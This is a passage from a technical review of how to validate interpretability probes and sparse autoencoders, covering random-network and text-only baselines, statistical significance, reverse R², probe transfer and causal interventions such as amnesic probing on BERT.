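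What counts as learned also depends on the null model. This one keeps Pythia's trained embeddings, so only what the blocks do counts as learned. If the null model had random embeddings instead, most of the 0.45 would also count.

A probe can fail these tests even when the information is present. If a probe is 95% accurate on both a trained network and random ones, the property is decodable from all of them, and the test shows only that training didn't make it more decodable. The paper explains the part-of-speech results this way, since much of the information is available from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. It suggests also trying a property that a linear probe can't read from the tokens, because random layers would then have much less information to pass along. A failed test also doesn't show that the model ignores the property.

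### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Random networks pose a similar problem for sparse autoencoders, which are trained without labels. To check whether an autoencoder's thousands of units correspond to concepts, researchers commonly have a language model describe each unit from examples of text that activates it. The auto-interpretability score measures how well that description predicts when the unit is active.

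Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of them with randomised weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). They randomised the weights in several ways, including drawing each one independently from a normal distribution. In many of these settings, the autoencoders scored similarly on auto-interpretability and reconstruction for the random and trained models. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

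The earlier paper *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used a different kind of random baseline, made of random directions in the activations of the same trained network. The learned units were consistently more interpretable than these directions and the paper's other baselines, especially in early layers. This held even when the researchers scored descriptions on randomly chosen text, which is a harder test than using the text that activates a unit most.

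These results are compatible because an autoencoder can find directions that are easier to describe than random directions, whether the network is trained or random. The 2023 comparison is evidence that the autoencoder picks directions better than chance does, but it is not evidence about whether the structure it finds came from training.

A defender of sparse autoencoders could reasonably reply that the units found in random networks are interpretable. Text is structured, and a random network preserves some of that structure, so a unit that is active only on the word "Tuesday" should score highly whether the network is trained or random. But if units for single words can get high scores, then high scores don't show that the autoencoder has found the more abstract concepts that a model computes, which is the stronger claim people often use them to support. Heap and colleagues similarly regard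 the usual metrics as useful, but want routine comparisons with random networks and separate measures of how abstract the units are.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes for these problems so far, such as limiting probe capacity and adding random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers reinvented one method at a time. This answers another possible objection, that these are early problems which better methods will fix without statistical tests.

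### Classifiers that see only the text

Many recent probes target behaviour that leaves traces in what the model writes. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. In the conversations they used, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back with a phrase like "No, that's false." The researchers trained linear probes on the activation at the end of the conversation to tell whether the model then gave in or held its position.

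The baseline was a classifier trained on word counts from the model's replies, weighted so that words found in most replies count for less. It used neither the model's activations nor the order of the words.

| Model | Type of claim | Probe AUROC | Word-count AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
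| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

A random-guess baseline of 0.5 makes all four probes look excellent, but a model that gives in tends to write things like "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", and the probe reads the activations after the model has written them. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that the Gemma probe may rely partly on such surface features. They take the larger differences for Llama as a sign that its activations contain some information one can't recover from the text alone.

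That last inference is too strong. By the data processing inequality, the activations can't contain more information about the label than the conversation does. The 0.08 gap shows only that the probe did better than a word count, which is a weak baseline. A classifier that also used word order or the user's messages might close the gap.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the assessment of a probe depends on the baseline it is compared with. The researchers tested the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model Qwen3 on hard mathematics problems. Their probe read the activations at each step of the model's written reasoning and predicted whether the final answer would be right. They compared it with a text-only classifier that used eleven features of the reasoning, such as how often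 the model checked its work or backtracked, the position of the final answer, and sentence length. Before evaluating the probes, the researchers decided that a probe had to beat the best text-only baseline by 0.05 AUROC to count as using information in the activations.

| Predictor | AUROC, 4B model | AUROC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Eleven text features, boosted decision trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
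| Eleven text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |

The probe beat the decision trees by about 0.036 in both models. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the margin, so the probe failed. If the researchers had stopped at logistic regression, the differences would have been about 0.06 and 0.07, and the same probe would have passed. Fixing the margin in advance kept them from changing it after seeing the results, but they also had to try a strong enough text classifier.

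A probe that misses the margin can still add information. When Subhnil and colleagues gave the probe's score to the decision trees as a twelfth feature, AUROC rose by between 0.034 and 0.041. Comparing the trees with and without the probe's score is often more useful, because someone who monitors a model can have both the text and the activations.

The baseline can be simpler still. The same researchers tried to locate the step at which a failing solution became unrecoverable, meaning that new attempts continued from that point almost never reached the right answer. Such steps usually come late, so they compared their probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps $L$:

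$$\text{predicted step} = \mathrm{round}\big(f \cdot (L-1)\big)$$

With $f = 0.75$, for example, the rule picks step 15 of a 21-step solution, regardless of its content. The researchers fitted $f$ on other problems. In the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, against 46.9% for the rule, and did worse than the rule in all ten runs. Without this baseline, 46.3% might well have looked like a success. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two training set-ups, so the activations may contain slightly more information about the step than the solution's length does. The labels were noisy, since they came from as few as four new attempts per step.

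Text-only baselines matter even more when the two groups of texts come from different sources. Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. One way to look for it is to train a probe to separate suspect items from items the model can't have seen. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reports that a classifier that didn't use the model was about 85.5% accurate on WikiMIA, a dataset that separates older Wikipedia text from text written after the model's training. Any probe on that dataset could succeed by telling older topics from newer ones.

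Braun proposed to declare a set of such "nuisance" features in advance and to subtract their accuracy from the probe's. The set contains:

- the average of the token embeddings, before any block has processed them
- counts of short character sequences
- simple statistics such as length, the share of digits and the average word length
- the probabilities that a different model, one that hasn't trained on the items, gives to the text

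The subtraction failed in simulations, even though the list includes most of what could separate the groups without memorisation. With no contamination, a test based on the largest difference across layers raised a false alarm 3% of the time with 96 control features, 53% with 400, and 98.8% with 1,200. Because the number of training examples stayed the same, the extra features reduced the control classifier's accuracy from 65.2% to 57.0%, so a probe that had learned nothing about contamination appeared to beat it.

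A baseline with more features isn't necessarily stronger, for the same reason that Pimentel and colleagues got negative gains for BERT over fastText. Reporting the best of several text-only classifiers, as Subhnil and colleagues did, partly guards against this problem.

### How far luck can go

A baseline also has a spread, and underestimating the spread turns luck into a finding. For AUROC there is a textbook formula. If the scores have nothing to do with the labels, and the test set has $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative cases, AUROC averages 0.5 with variance

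$$\sigma_0^2 = \frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}$$

With 150 cases of each kind, $\sigma_0$ is about 0.033, and an AUROC above 0.555 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

The formula assumes that the scoring rule was fixed before anyone looked at the test labels. Most probe studies instead use cross-validation, which divides the data into folds, scores each fold with a probe trained on the others, and pools the scores. Every label then helps train the probes that score the other folds, so the scores are not independent of the labels.

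Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, ran their whole procedure for detecting demographic information on random noise, up to 1,000 times per setting, so any detection was false. The AUROC values were spread 1.17 to 1.31 times as widely as the formula predicts, and tests at the 5% level gave false positives 6.7% to 11% of the time.

Researchers often repeat cross-validation with several random seeds and average the results. Treating five seeds as independent experiments divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{5}$, even though all five split the same sample. This more common shortcut raised false positives much further, to between 22% and 37%.

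Hai and Li multiplied $\sigma_0$ by 1.4, which reduced false positives to between 1.7% and 4.1%. In the example above, this raises the threshold from 0.555 to about 0.577, so an AUROC of 0.56 would no longer count as a detection. Counting five seeds as independent would have lowered the threshold to about 0.525. The factor of 1.4 is specific to their procedure, and it failed even there when they sampled more sentences than they had, which duplicated some. Other researchers would do better to run their own procedure on noise than to reuse this factor.

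Shuffling the labels and retraining the probe does much the same thing without a formula, because each new probe varies as the real one would. In Braun's simulations, this kind of test gave false positives 2% to 2.5% of the time. Resampling the test items without retraining the probe gave false positives up to 8.7% of the time, because it left out the variation from training.

Li and Kim (2026) used shuffled labels as a baseline in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, which tested whether 25 language models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They used a simple probe, the average activation of the grammatical sentences minus the average of the ungrammatical ones. For each configuration, they ran it 100 times on different random samples, usually of 1,600 sentences, and compared the results with those of probes fitted to shuffled labels. A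 probe counted as successful only if it passed a t-test and was on average at least 5% more accurate than the shuffled version.

The 5% requirement matters because the 100 runs draw on the same pool of sentences. They are no more independent than Hai and Li's seeds, so very small differences will be significant in a t-test that treats them as separate experiments. Li and Kim chose the threshold by looking at a point in the sentence where the probe ought to fail. "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" are equally grammatical up to the word "dogs". Probes at that position differed from the baseline by between −2.6% and 1.7%, so 5% leaves some room.

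Even a careful baseline can add uncertainty when researchers have to estimate it. After the simple subtraction failed, Braun instead compared the probe's accuracy across layers, using weights that sum to zero so that anything subtracted equally from every layer cancels out. Ordinary differences between texts are also easier for a probe to detect at some layers than at others, so Braun split the uncontaminated reference items into two groups, measured how well a probe could tell them apart at each layer, and subtracted the resulting pattern.

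Braun then tried the method on a model whose developers had deliberately included some test questions in its training data, either 7 or 50 times. One of four tests was significant (p = 0.0075), but oddly, it was for the questions the model had seen 7 times. Across different random splits, the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution Braun was using to judge the result. Accounting for this raised the p-value to 0.0745.

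## Checking how the property sits in the representation and whether the probe transfers

If a probe scores higher on the trained model than on every random network, training has made something easier to read. But the property may still account for little of the variation in the activations, and the probe may rely on a pattern that doesn't hold on slightly different data. Kutluozen and colleagues propose tests for both problems, and they begin with why random networks do so well.

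### Why random features are enough

Each unit in a random network computes its own arbitrary nonlinear function of the input, and a linear probe learns a weighted sum of these functions. With few units the sum can only be a crude approximation, but with enough units it can approximate almost any smooth function, much as enough waves of different lengths can add up to any smooth curve. The network needn't have learned anything about that function, because all the fitting happens in the probe's weights.

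The formal result concerns $k$ properties $z(x)$ of an input $x$ and an activation $f(x)$ made of $d$ random features. $K$ is a bound on the size of the features. $R$ is a bound on how complicated each property is, measured by the size of the weights one would need to build it from an unlimited supply of such features. If

$$d \ge \frac{kK^2R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, some matrix $W$ satisfies

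$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wf(x)-z(x)\|^2 \le \epsilon$$

The proof treats each property as an average over all possible random features. A network of width $d$ contains a random sample of $d$ features. The squared error of a sample average shrinks in proportion to $1/d$, so doubling the width halves the bound on the squared error.

This guarantees only that good weights exist, and a probe with too few training examples may not find them. For a complicated property, $R$ may also be so large that no practical network is wide enough.

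### A stricter standard

An accurate probe is compatible with two pictures of a network. In one, the property is among the main things that make the activations vary. In the other, it is one of countless quantities that a probe could read from a rich jumble of features. Kutluozen and colleagues call the first a linear world model, which they define as

$$f(x) = W\tilde z(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 \le \sigma^2\|W\|_F^2$$

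Here $\tilde z$ is the properties rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one, $\mu$ is the average activation, and $\varepsilon$ is a remainder uncorrelated with the properties. The properties account for a variance of $\|W\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $W$, and $\sigma^2$ limits how large the remainder can be relative to that variance. When $\sigma^2$ is small, the activations are close to a linear function of the properties plus the constant $\mu$.

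The first test of this is reverse R², which runs the regression backwards and predicts the activations from the properties:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - W_{\text{rev}}z(x) - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f\|^2}$$

The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers compare artificial networks with brains. For example, *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) predicts the activity of each recorded neuron from a model's activations, then predicts the activation of each of the model's units from the neurons.

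Even perfectly encoded properties may have a low reverse R², because $r$ independent properties can fill at most $r$ directions. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along the activations' principal directions, from largest to smallest, the ceiling is

$$C_r = \frac{\sum_{i \le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

The second test, spectral concentration, computes reverse R² on only the $r$ directions with the most variance, after rescaling each to a variance of one. In the third test, transfer, researchers train a probe on data of one style and test it on data of another style with the same underlying properties.

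Suppose an activation has 100 numbers. The first two are the position and size of a circle in a picture, each with a variance of one. The other 98 are uncorrelated with these and with each other, and each has variance $s^2$. A probe can copy the first two numbers and get a perfect forward R², the ordinary kind, but

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{2}{2+98s^2}$$

| $s^2$ | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration |
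|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0 |

In the second row, reverse R² is low even though position and size are the two largest sources of variation, because 98 small sources together account for much of the variation. The two properties sit in minor directions only in the third row. Reverse R² alone can't distinguish these situations, so it should be reported with the ceiling.

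### Three networks with perfect probes

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on the simulation with two known quantities. They passed the quantities through a fixed layer of 256 random waves and then through a small network, which they either left random or trained to output the quantities. They trained some of the networks with weight decay.

As the random network grew wider, its reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. At a width of 1,024, all three kinds of network had a forward R² of 1.000, but reverse R² was 0.99 for the network trained with weight decay and 0.78 for the one trained without it. According to the researchers, reading a quantity from a low-variance direction takes large output weights, so penalising large weights pushes the quantities into the main directions.

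The other two tests separated the networks less well. At the same width, the random network's spectral concentration was 0.71, up from 0.16 at a width of four. A probe trained on the central part of the range and tested on the outer part still got an R² of 0.89 on the random network. Passing either test is therefore weak evidence when a network is very wide compared with the number of properties.

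### Pretrained vision models

For real models, the researchers built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. The same layouts appear in two styles, underwater and Western, with 10,000 images in each. The probes predict twelve position coordinates.

The table compares trained models with random versions of the same architecture. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images, DeiT learned to classify images, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. These four are transformers, while ResNet-50 is the older kind of network that Alain and Bengio probed. The last column gives the correlation between the true positions and those predicted by a probe trained on the other style.

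| Model (trained / random) | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Cross-style correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
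| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

Training the base DINOv3 model raised forward R² by about two fifths and reverse R² about eightfold. But none of the transformers is close to a linear world model of the twelve positions, since the positions account for only 26% to 38% of the ceiling. Position can be decoded slightly better from the larger DINOv3 models than from the small one, but it accounts for less of their variance, probably because they also encode more about other things. Reverse R² is therefore a poor measure of a model's quality.

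Kutluozen and colleagues regard transfer as their strongest evidence that DINOv3 learned position, because it still outperformed the random network when the style changed. But CLIP's random version transferred almost as well as its trained one, and ResNet-50's random version transferred better than its trained one, although the researchers leave ResNet-50 out of their counts because its random version isn't a clean control. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, and without any adjustment DINOv3's cross-style R² fell as low as −58.8. After the researchers adjusted the scale on half of the new images, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

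On simpler pictures, a random network can score higher than a trained one. For dSprites, a set of plain shapes on an empty background, reverse R² was 0.61 for a random DINOv3 and 0.09 for the trained one. A few properties cause most of the variation between pixels in such pictures, so a network that merely passes the pixels along scores highly. On photographs of faces with forty labelled attributes, the trained models again scored higher, reaching 28% to 36% of the ceiling, compared with 7% to 11% for the random ones.

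The researchers therefore treat the tests as necessary conditions only. A low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen properties, but not other kinds of encoding, and a high score doesn't establish that the network learned anything. Suppose the activations consist entirely of a point on a circle, and the property is the point's angle, spread evenly from 0 to $2\pi$. Reverse R² is only $3/\pi^2$, or about 0.30, because a straight line fits a circle badly. Describing the angle by its sine and cosine instead raises reverse R² to 1. In practice, the choice of description reversed the comparison between trained and random networks for two of six pairs of model and benchmark.

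### Does low variance count against a property?

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input, one easy and one hard. It answered both perfectly on new data. In the layer just before the output, the answer to the easy question explained over 50% of the variance and the answer to the hard one about 5%, although the network needed both equally.

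Part of the difference comes from the order of learning, since training on the hard question first narrowed the gap. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the original experiments, found similar effects from other causes, such as how common a feature was in the data. A property's share of the variance therefore depends partly on how the model was trained.

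Variance alone cannot show whether a network uses a property, because rescaling can change an activation's variance without changing the network's outputs. For example, dividing one number in a layer's activations by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights on it by ten leaves the outputs the same but reduces that number's variance by a factor of a hundred.

Ignoring variance doesn't work either. Lampinen and colleagues point out that many directions in a network are just noise, and a measure that weighted every direction equally would count them all. The problem is worse for reverse R², which could no longer distinguish between different arrangements of the properties. If researchers rescale all $d$ directions to equal variance, any $k$ independent properties that a linear probe can decode perfectly have a reverse R² of exactly $k/d$, which is 0.016 for 12 properties and 768 directions.

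Low variance therefore shouldn't count against the claim that a network represents or uses a property, but it does count against the stronger claim that the property is one of the main axes along which the network organises its inputs. Methods that look for the directions of highest variance will also miss a low-variance property.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

Networks may also encode more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a solid object casting a flat shadow. Every concept can be linearly represented, meaning it has its own direction in the activations, without any linear probe being able to recover it. The probe may still look accurate if the test data contain the same combinations of concepts as the training data.

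Suppose there are three concepts, and every training example contains either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3. Concept 1 is then present exactly when concept 3 is absent, so a probe for concept 1 can succeed by detecting the absence of concept 3. A probe that does this will fail on examples that contain concepts 1 and 3.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues withheld combinations in this way in simulations. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes were 83% accurate on new combinations. Sparse coding, which takes each activation separately and searches for a small set of concept directions that add up to it, was 92% accurate. It reached about 97% when given the true directions, so the activations contained the information. With many more concepts, however, sparse coding failed to learn the right directions and was less accurate than the linear probe.

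The theory suggests that large models could have this problem. If a model had a million possible concepts, with a hundred active at once, nonlinear recovery would need about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000. So far, the failure has been shown only in simulations, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. On ordinary text classification with Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and linear probes 95.6%.

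Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, approach the problem from the other side. They assume that linear probes trained on a limited set of combinations work on all of them, and that probes trained on different sets agree in their probabilities. For concepts with two values, they prove that the activation must then be a sum of one vector per concept:

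$$f(x) = \sum_{i} u_{i,c_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}) \perp (u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) \ \text{ for } i \neq j$$

Here $c_i$ is the value of concept $i$. Changing one concept always shifts the activation in the same way, at right angles to the shift for any other concept. The shifts don't have to be large, so a property with little variance can meet the condition.

Uselis and colleagues then measured how well such sums fit the activations of CLIP, DINO and SigLIP models. The R² was 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random network, depending on the dataset. Probes on models with a better fit were also more accurate on combinations missing from the probes' training data. This supports reporting accuracy on held-out combinations as a direct test of whether a probe transfers.

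For language, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses pairs of sentences whose moral meaning depends on a mild word, such as giving the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. The pairs use four constructions that share almost none of these words. When trained on three constructions and tested on the fourth, probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, were 84.8% accurate, compared with 59.8% for a classifier that used only word counts.

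Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral meaning from context. The transfer is impressive, but it could also occur if the model had learned only that "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are pleasant words and "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are unpleasant ones. The comparison with word counts doesn't rule this out, because word counts treat every new word as unrelated to the old ones. A classifier on the model's word embeddings would be a fairer baseline.

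### When the data shift

A probe can fail on new data even when the activations still contain the property. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one kind of task separated correct from incorrect answers poorly on another, especially when the answers were long. Probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still worked well, so the activations contained the information in each case but represented it differently. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports similar problems when inputs shift to long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

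Some probes still work when the data changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests a probe for binding errors, in which a model mixes up which items in its prompt belong together. With its weights frozen, the probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested. This held for new vocabulary, new distracting text and a new amount of interference, with an average advantage of 0.10.

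A score can also fall because the new data contain less information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies well, a model has to infer how much the true effects vary between them. The probe's target was the total weight of the evidence, and Garg compared its R² with a floor, the best prediction from the studies' reported error margins alone, and a ceiling, the best prediction from the full input:

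$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| $U$ | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's R² fell by more than a third, but its share of the available range didn't fall. Garg concludes that only the data lost information, not the representation. I find that convincing for this one quantity, but the error of the model's own estimates rose from within 3% of an ideal estimator's error to more than twice that error, so something else in the model probably degraded.

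When a frozen probe fails on shifted data, the sensible next step is to train a new probe on that data. If the new probe succeeds, the encoding has changed. If it also fails, researchers should compare its score with the ceiling before attributing the failure to the model.

### Differences that remain when accuracy stops rising

Accuracy can't distinguish two networks once probes on both are nearly perfect. Reblitz-Richardson proposes a measure called fragility, based on how much random noise it takes to break a trained probe. For layer $\ell$ with activation $h_\ell$ and probe $g_\ell$, the critical noise is

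$$\sigma^*_\ell = \min\{\sigma : \mathrm{accuracy}(g_\ell,\ h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

One tries a list of noise levels, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and reports the first level at which accuracy drops below 60%. A low level means the encoding is fragile.

During OLMo-2 1B's training, probes that separated moral from neutral sentences reached 94% accuracy by step 4,000 and had barely improved by step 36,000. Over the same period, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7, mostly because of the scale of the activations rather than because the encoding became more brittle. Activations in late layers are about eight times as large as in early ones, so the same noise disrupts them less. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer to the same typical size, critical noise barely changed, going from 13.8 to 15.0.

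One difference remained after the correction. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of an early version of the model on fables and fairy tales, repetitive statements like "Stealing is wrong", or Darwin's writings. Probe accuracy was 74% or 75% for all three. Rescaled critical noise was 1.37 for the repetitive statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95% interval for the difference between the stories and the repetitive statements ran from 0.01 to 0.91, so the result hints that measuring fragility can reveal something accuracy misses, but the experiment needs repeating.

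Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a measure called capacity that requires no trained probe. They project the activations onto random dimensions and find the smallest number of dimensions, $N^*$, at which the two classes are still linearly separable. Capacity is $2/N^*$, so it is high when a few random dimensions are enough to separate the classes.

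Chun and colleagues applied it to Ministral 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, while the model evaluated nested true-or-false expressions one step at a time. The capacity for each intermediate result peaked just before the model wrote that result, fell almost to the random baseline, and rose again when a later step needed the result. Probe accuracy, however, stayed above 90% for two steps after the first peak. The researchers describe this as a difference between "retention", which a probe detects, and "readiness" for use in a computation.

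The second peak also appeared when they stopped the model from writing out the earlier results, so it wasn't just preparation for repeating them. But the timing is only a correlation. Showing that the model needs high capacity to use a result would require changing the activations at those moments.

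## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can decode a property that never affects the network's output. Training a network to give the right answers doesn't necessarily make it discard information it doesn't need, so a property of the input can persist through its layers without affecting the answer.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with training data in which a property couldn't help with the task. Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers started with about 393,000 such pairs and kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large random samples of the full dataset. They then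 probed both versions for tense, using separate sentences in the past and present. They repeated the experiment for the number of the subject and the object, keeping only singular ones in the training data.

The table shows results for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Chance accuracy is 50%, and the test verbs and nouns didn't occur in the probe's training data, so the probe couldn't have memorised them.

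| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training (%) | Probe accuracy, property held constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across four kinds of network, the largest gap between the two versions was 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to between 61% and 64% but was still about the same in both versions.

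The filtering was imperfect, because the automatic labels for tense agreed with the original ones only 89% of the time. Training on almost no present-tense sentences also does little to teach a network to ignore tense. A second experiment avoided both problems. The researchers trained networks on random strings of the letters *a* and *b* to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random place in a random half of the strings, so its presence varied but was irrelevant to the answer. Probes still detected the *c* well above chance. The probes were less accurate on smaller networks, although those networks did the task just as well, which suggests that spare capacity makes it easier for a network to retain irrelevant information.

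### Three ways to change an activation

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers change an activation during a run, let the later layers compute as usual, and see what happens to the output. Suppose a probe has found a direction $w$ of length one, and its reading of an activation $h$ is $w \cdot h$.

The simplest intervention is removal, also called ablation, which subtracts the part of the activation that lies along $w$:

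$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

For example, let $h = (1, 2)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. The reading is $0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2$, so $h' = (1, 2) - 2.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.32, 0.24)$. The new reading is zero, as it will be for every other activation after the same treatment.

A researcher can instead set the reading to some chosen value $a$:

$$h' = h + (a - w \cdot h)\,w$$

With $a = -1$, the example becomes $(-0.92, -0.56)$. This is a more specific test than removal. If $w$ encodes tense, changing the reading from past to present should make the model continue in the present tense, whereas almost any damage could make its predictions worse. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe was highly accurate but pushing activations along its direction didn't reliably change the model's behaviour.

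The third intervention, activation patching, takes the new value from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". One stores an activation from that run and substitutes it for the model's own activation in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the activation matters for recalling where a landmark is. One can also swap only the reading along $w$. If the other input's activation is $(1, -2)$, its reading is $-1$, and the result is again $(-0.92, -0.56)$. Researchers also use swaps to score explanations of whole algorithms and circuits.

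Any of these edits can give the later layers an activation that no input produces. If readings normally lie between 5 and 9, setting them to zero puts them well outside that range. A swapped reading comes from a real input, but the rest of the activation comes from a different one, and the two may never occur together.

### Removing part of speech from BERT

Removing one direction usually isn't enough, because a new probe can find the same property in the directions that remain. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore repeat the removal:

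1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the directions it uses from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the stripped activations to the rest of the model and measure how much worse it does its own task.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words. They used two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, because removing enough directions of any kind will damage a model. The second gave the true labels back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output step. If accuracy recovered, losing the property was enough to explain the damage.

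In the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label), % | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal, % | After removing random directions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
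| Type of name | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing would, yet removing the boundary information did no harm when BERT could see the word it had to predict. When that word was hidden, removing the information lowered BERT's accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that can be decoded from a layer but is barely used after it.

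We can infer much less from the row for grammatical relations. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

Elazar and colleagues report a rank correlation of only about 0.09 between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, since with six properties a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant. It also doesn't account for baselines. If we measure the probe's accuracy relative to always guessing the most common label, and the damage relative to removing random directions, the same table gives a correlation of about 0.5. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear exception is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

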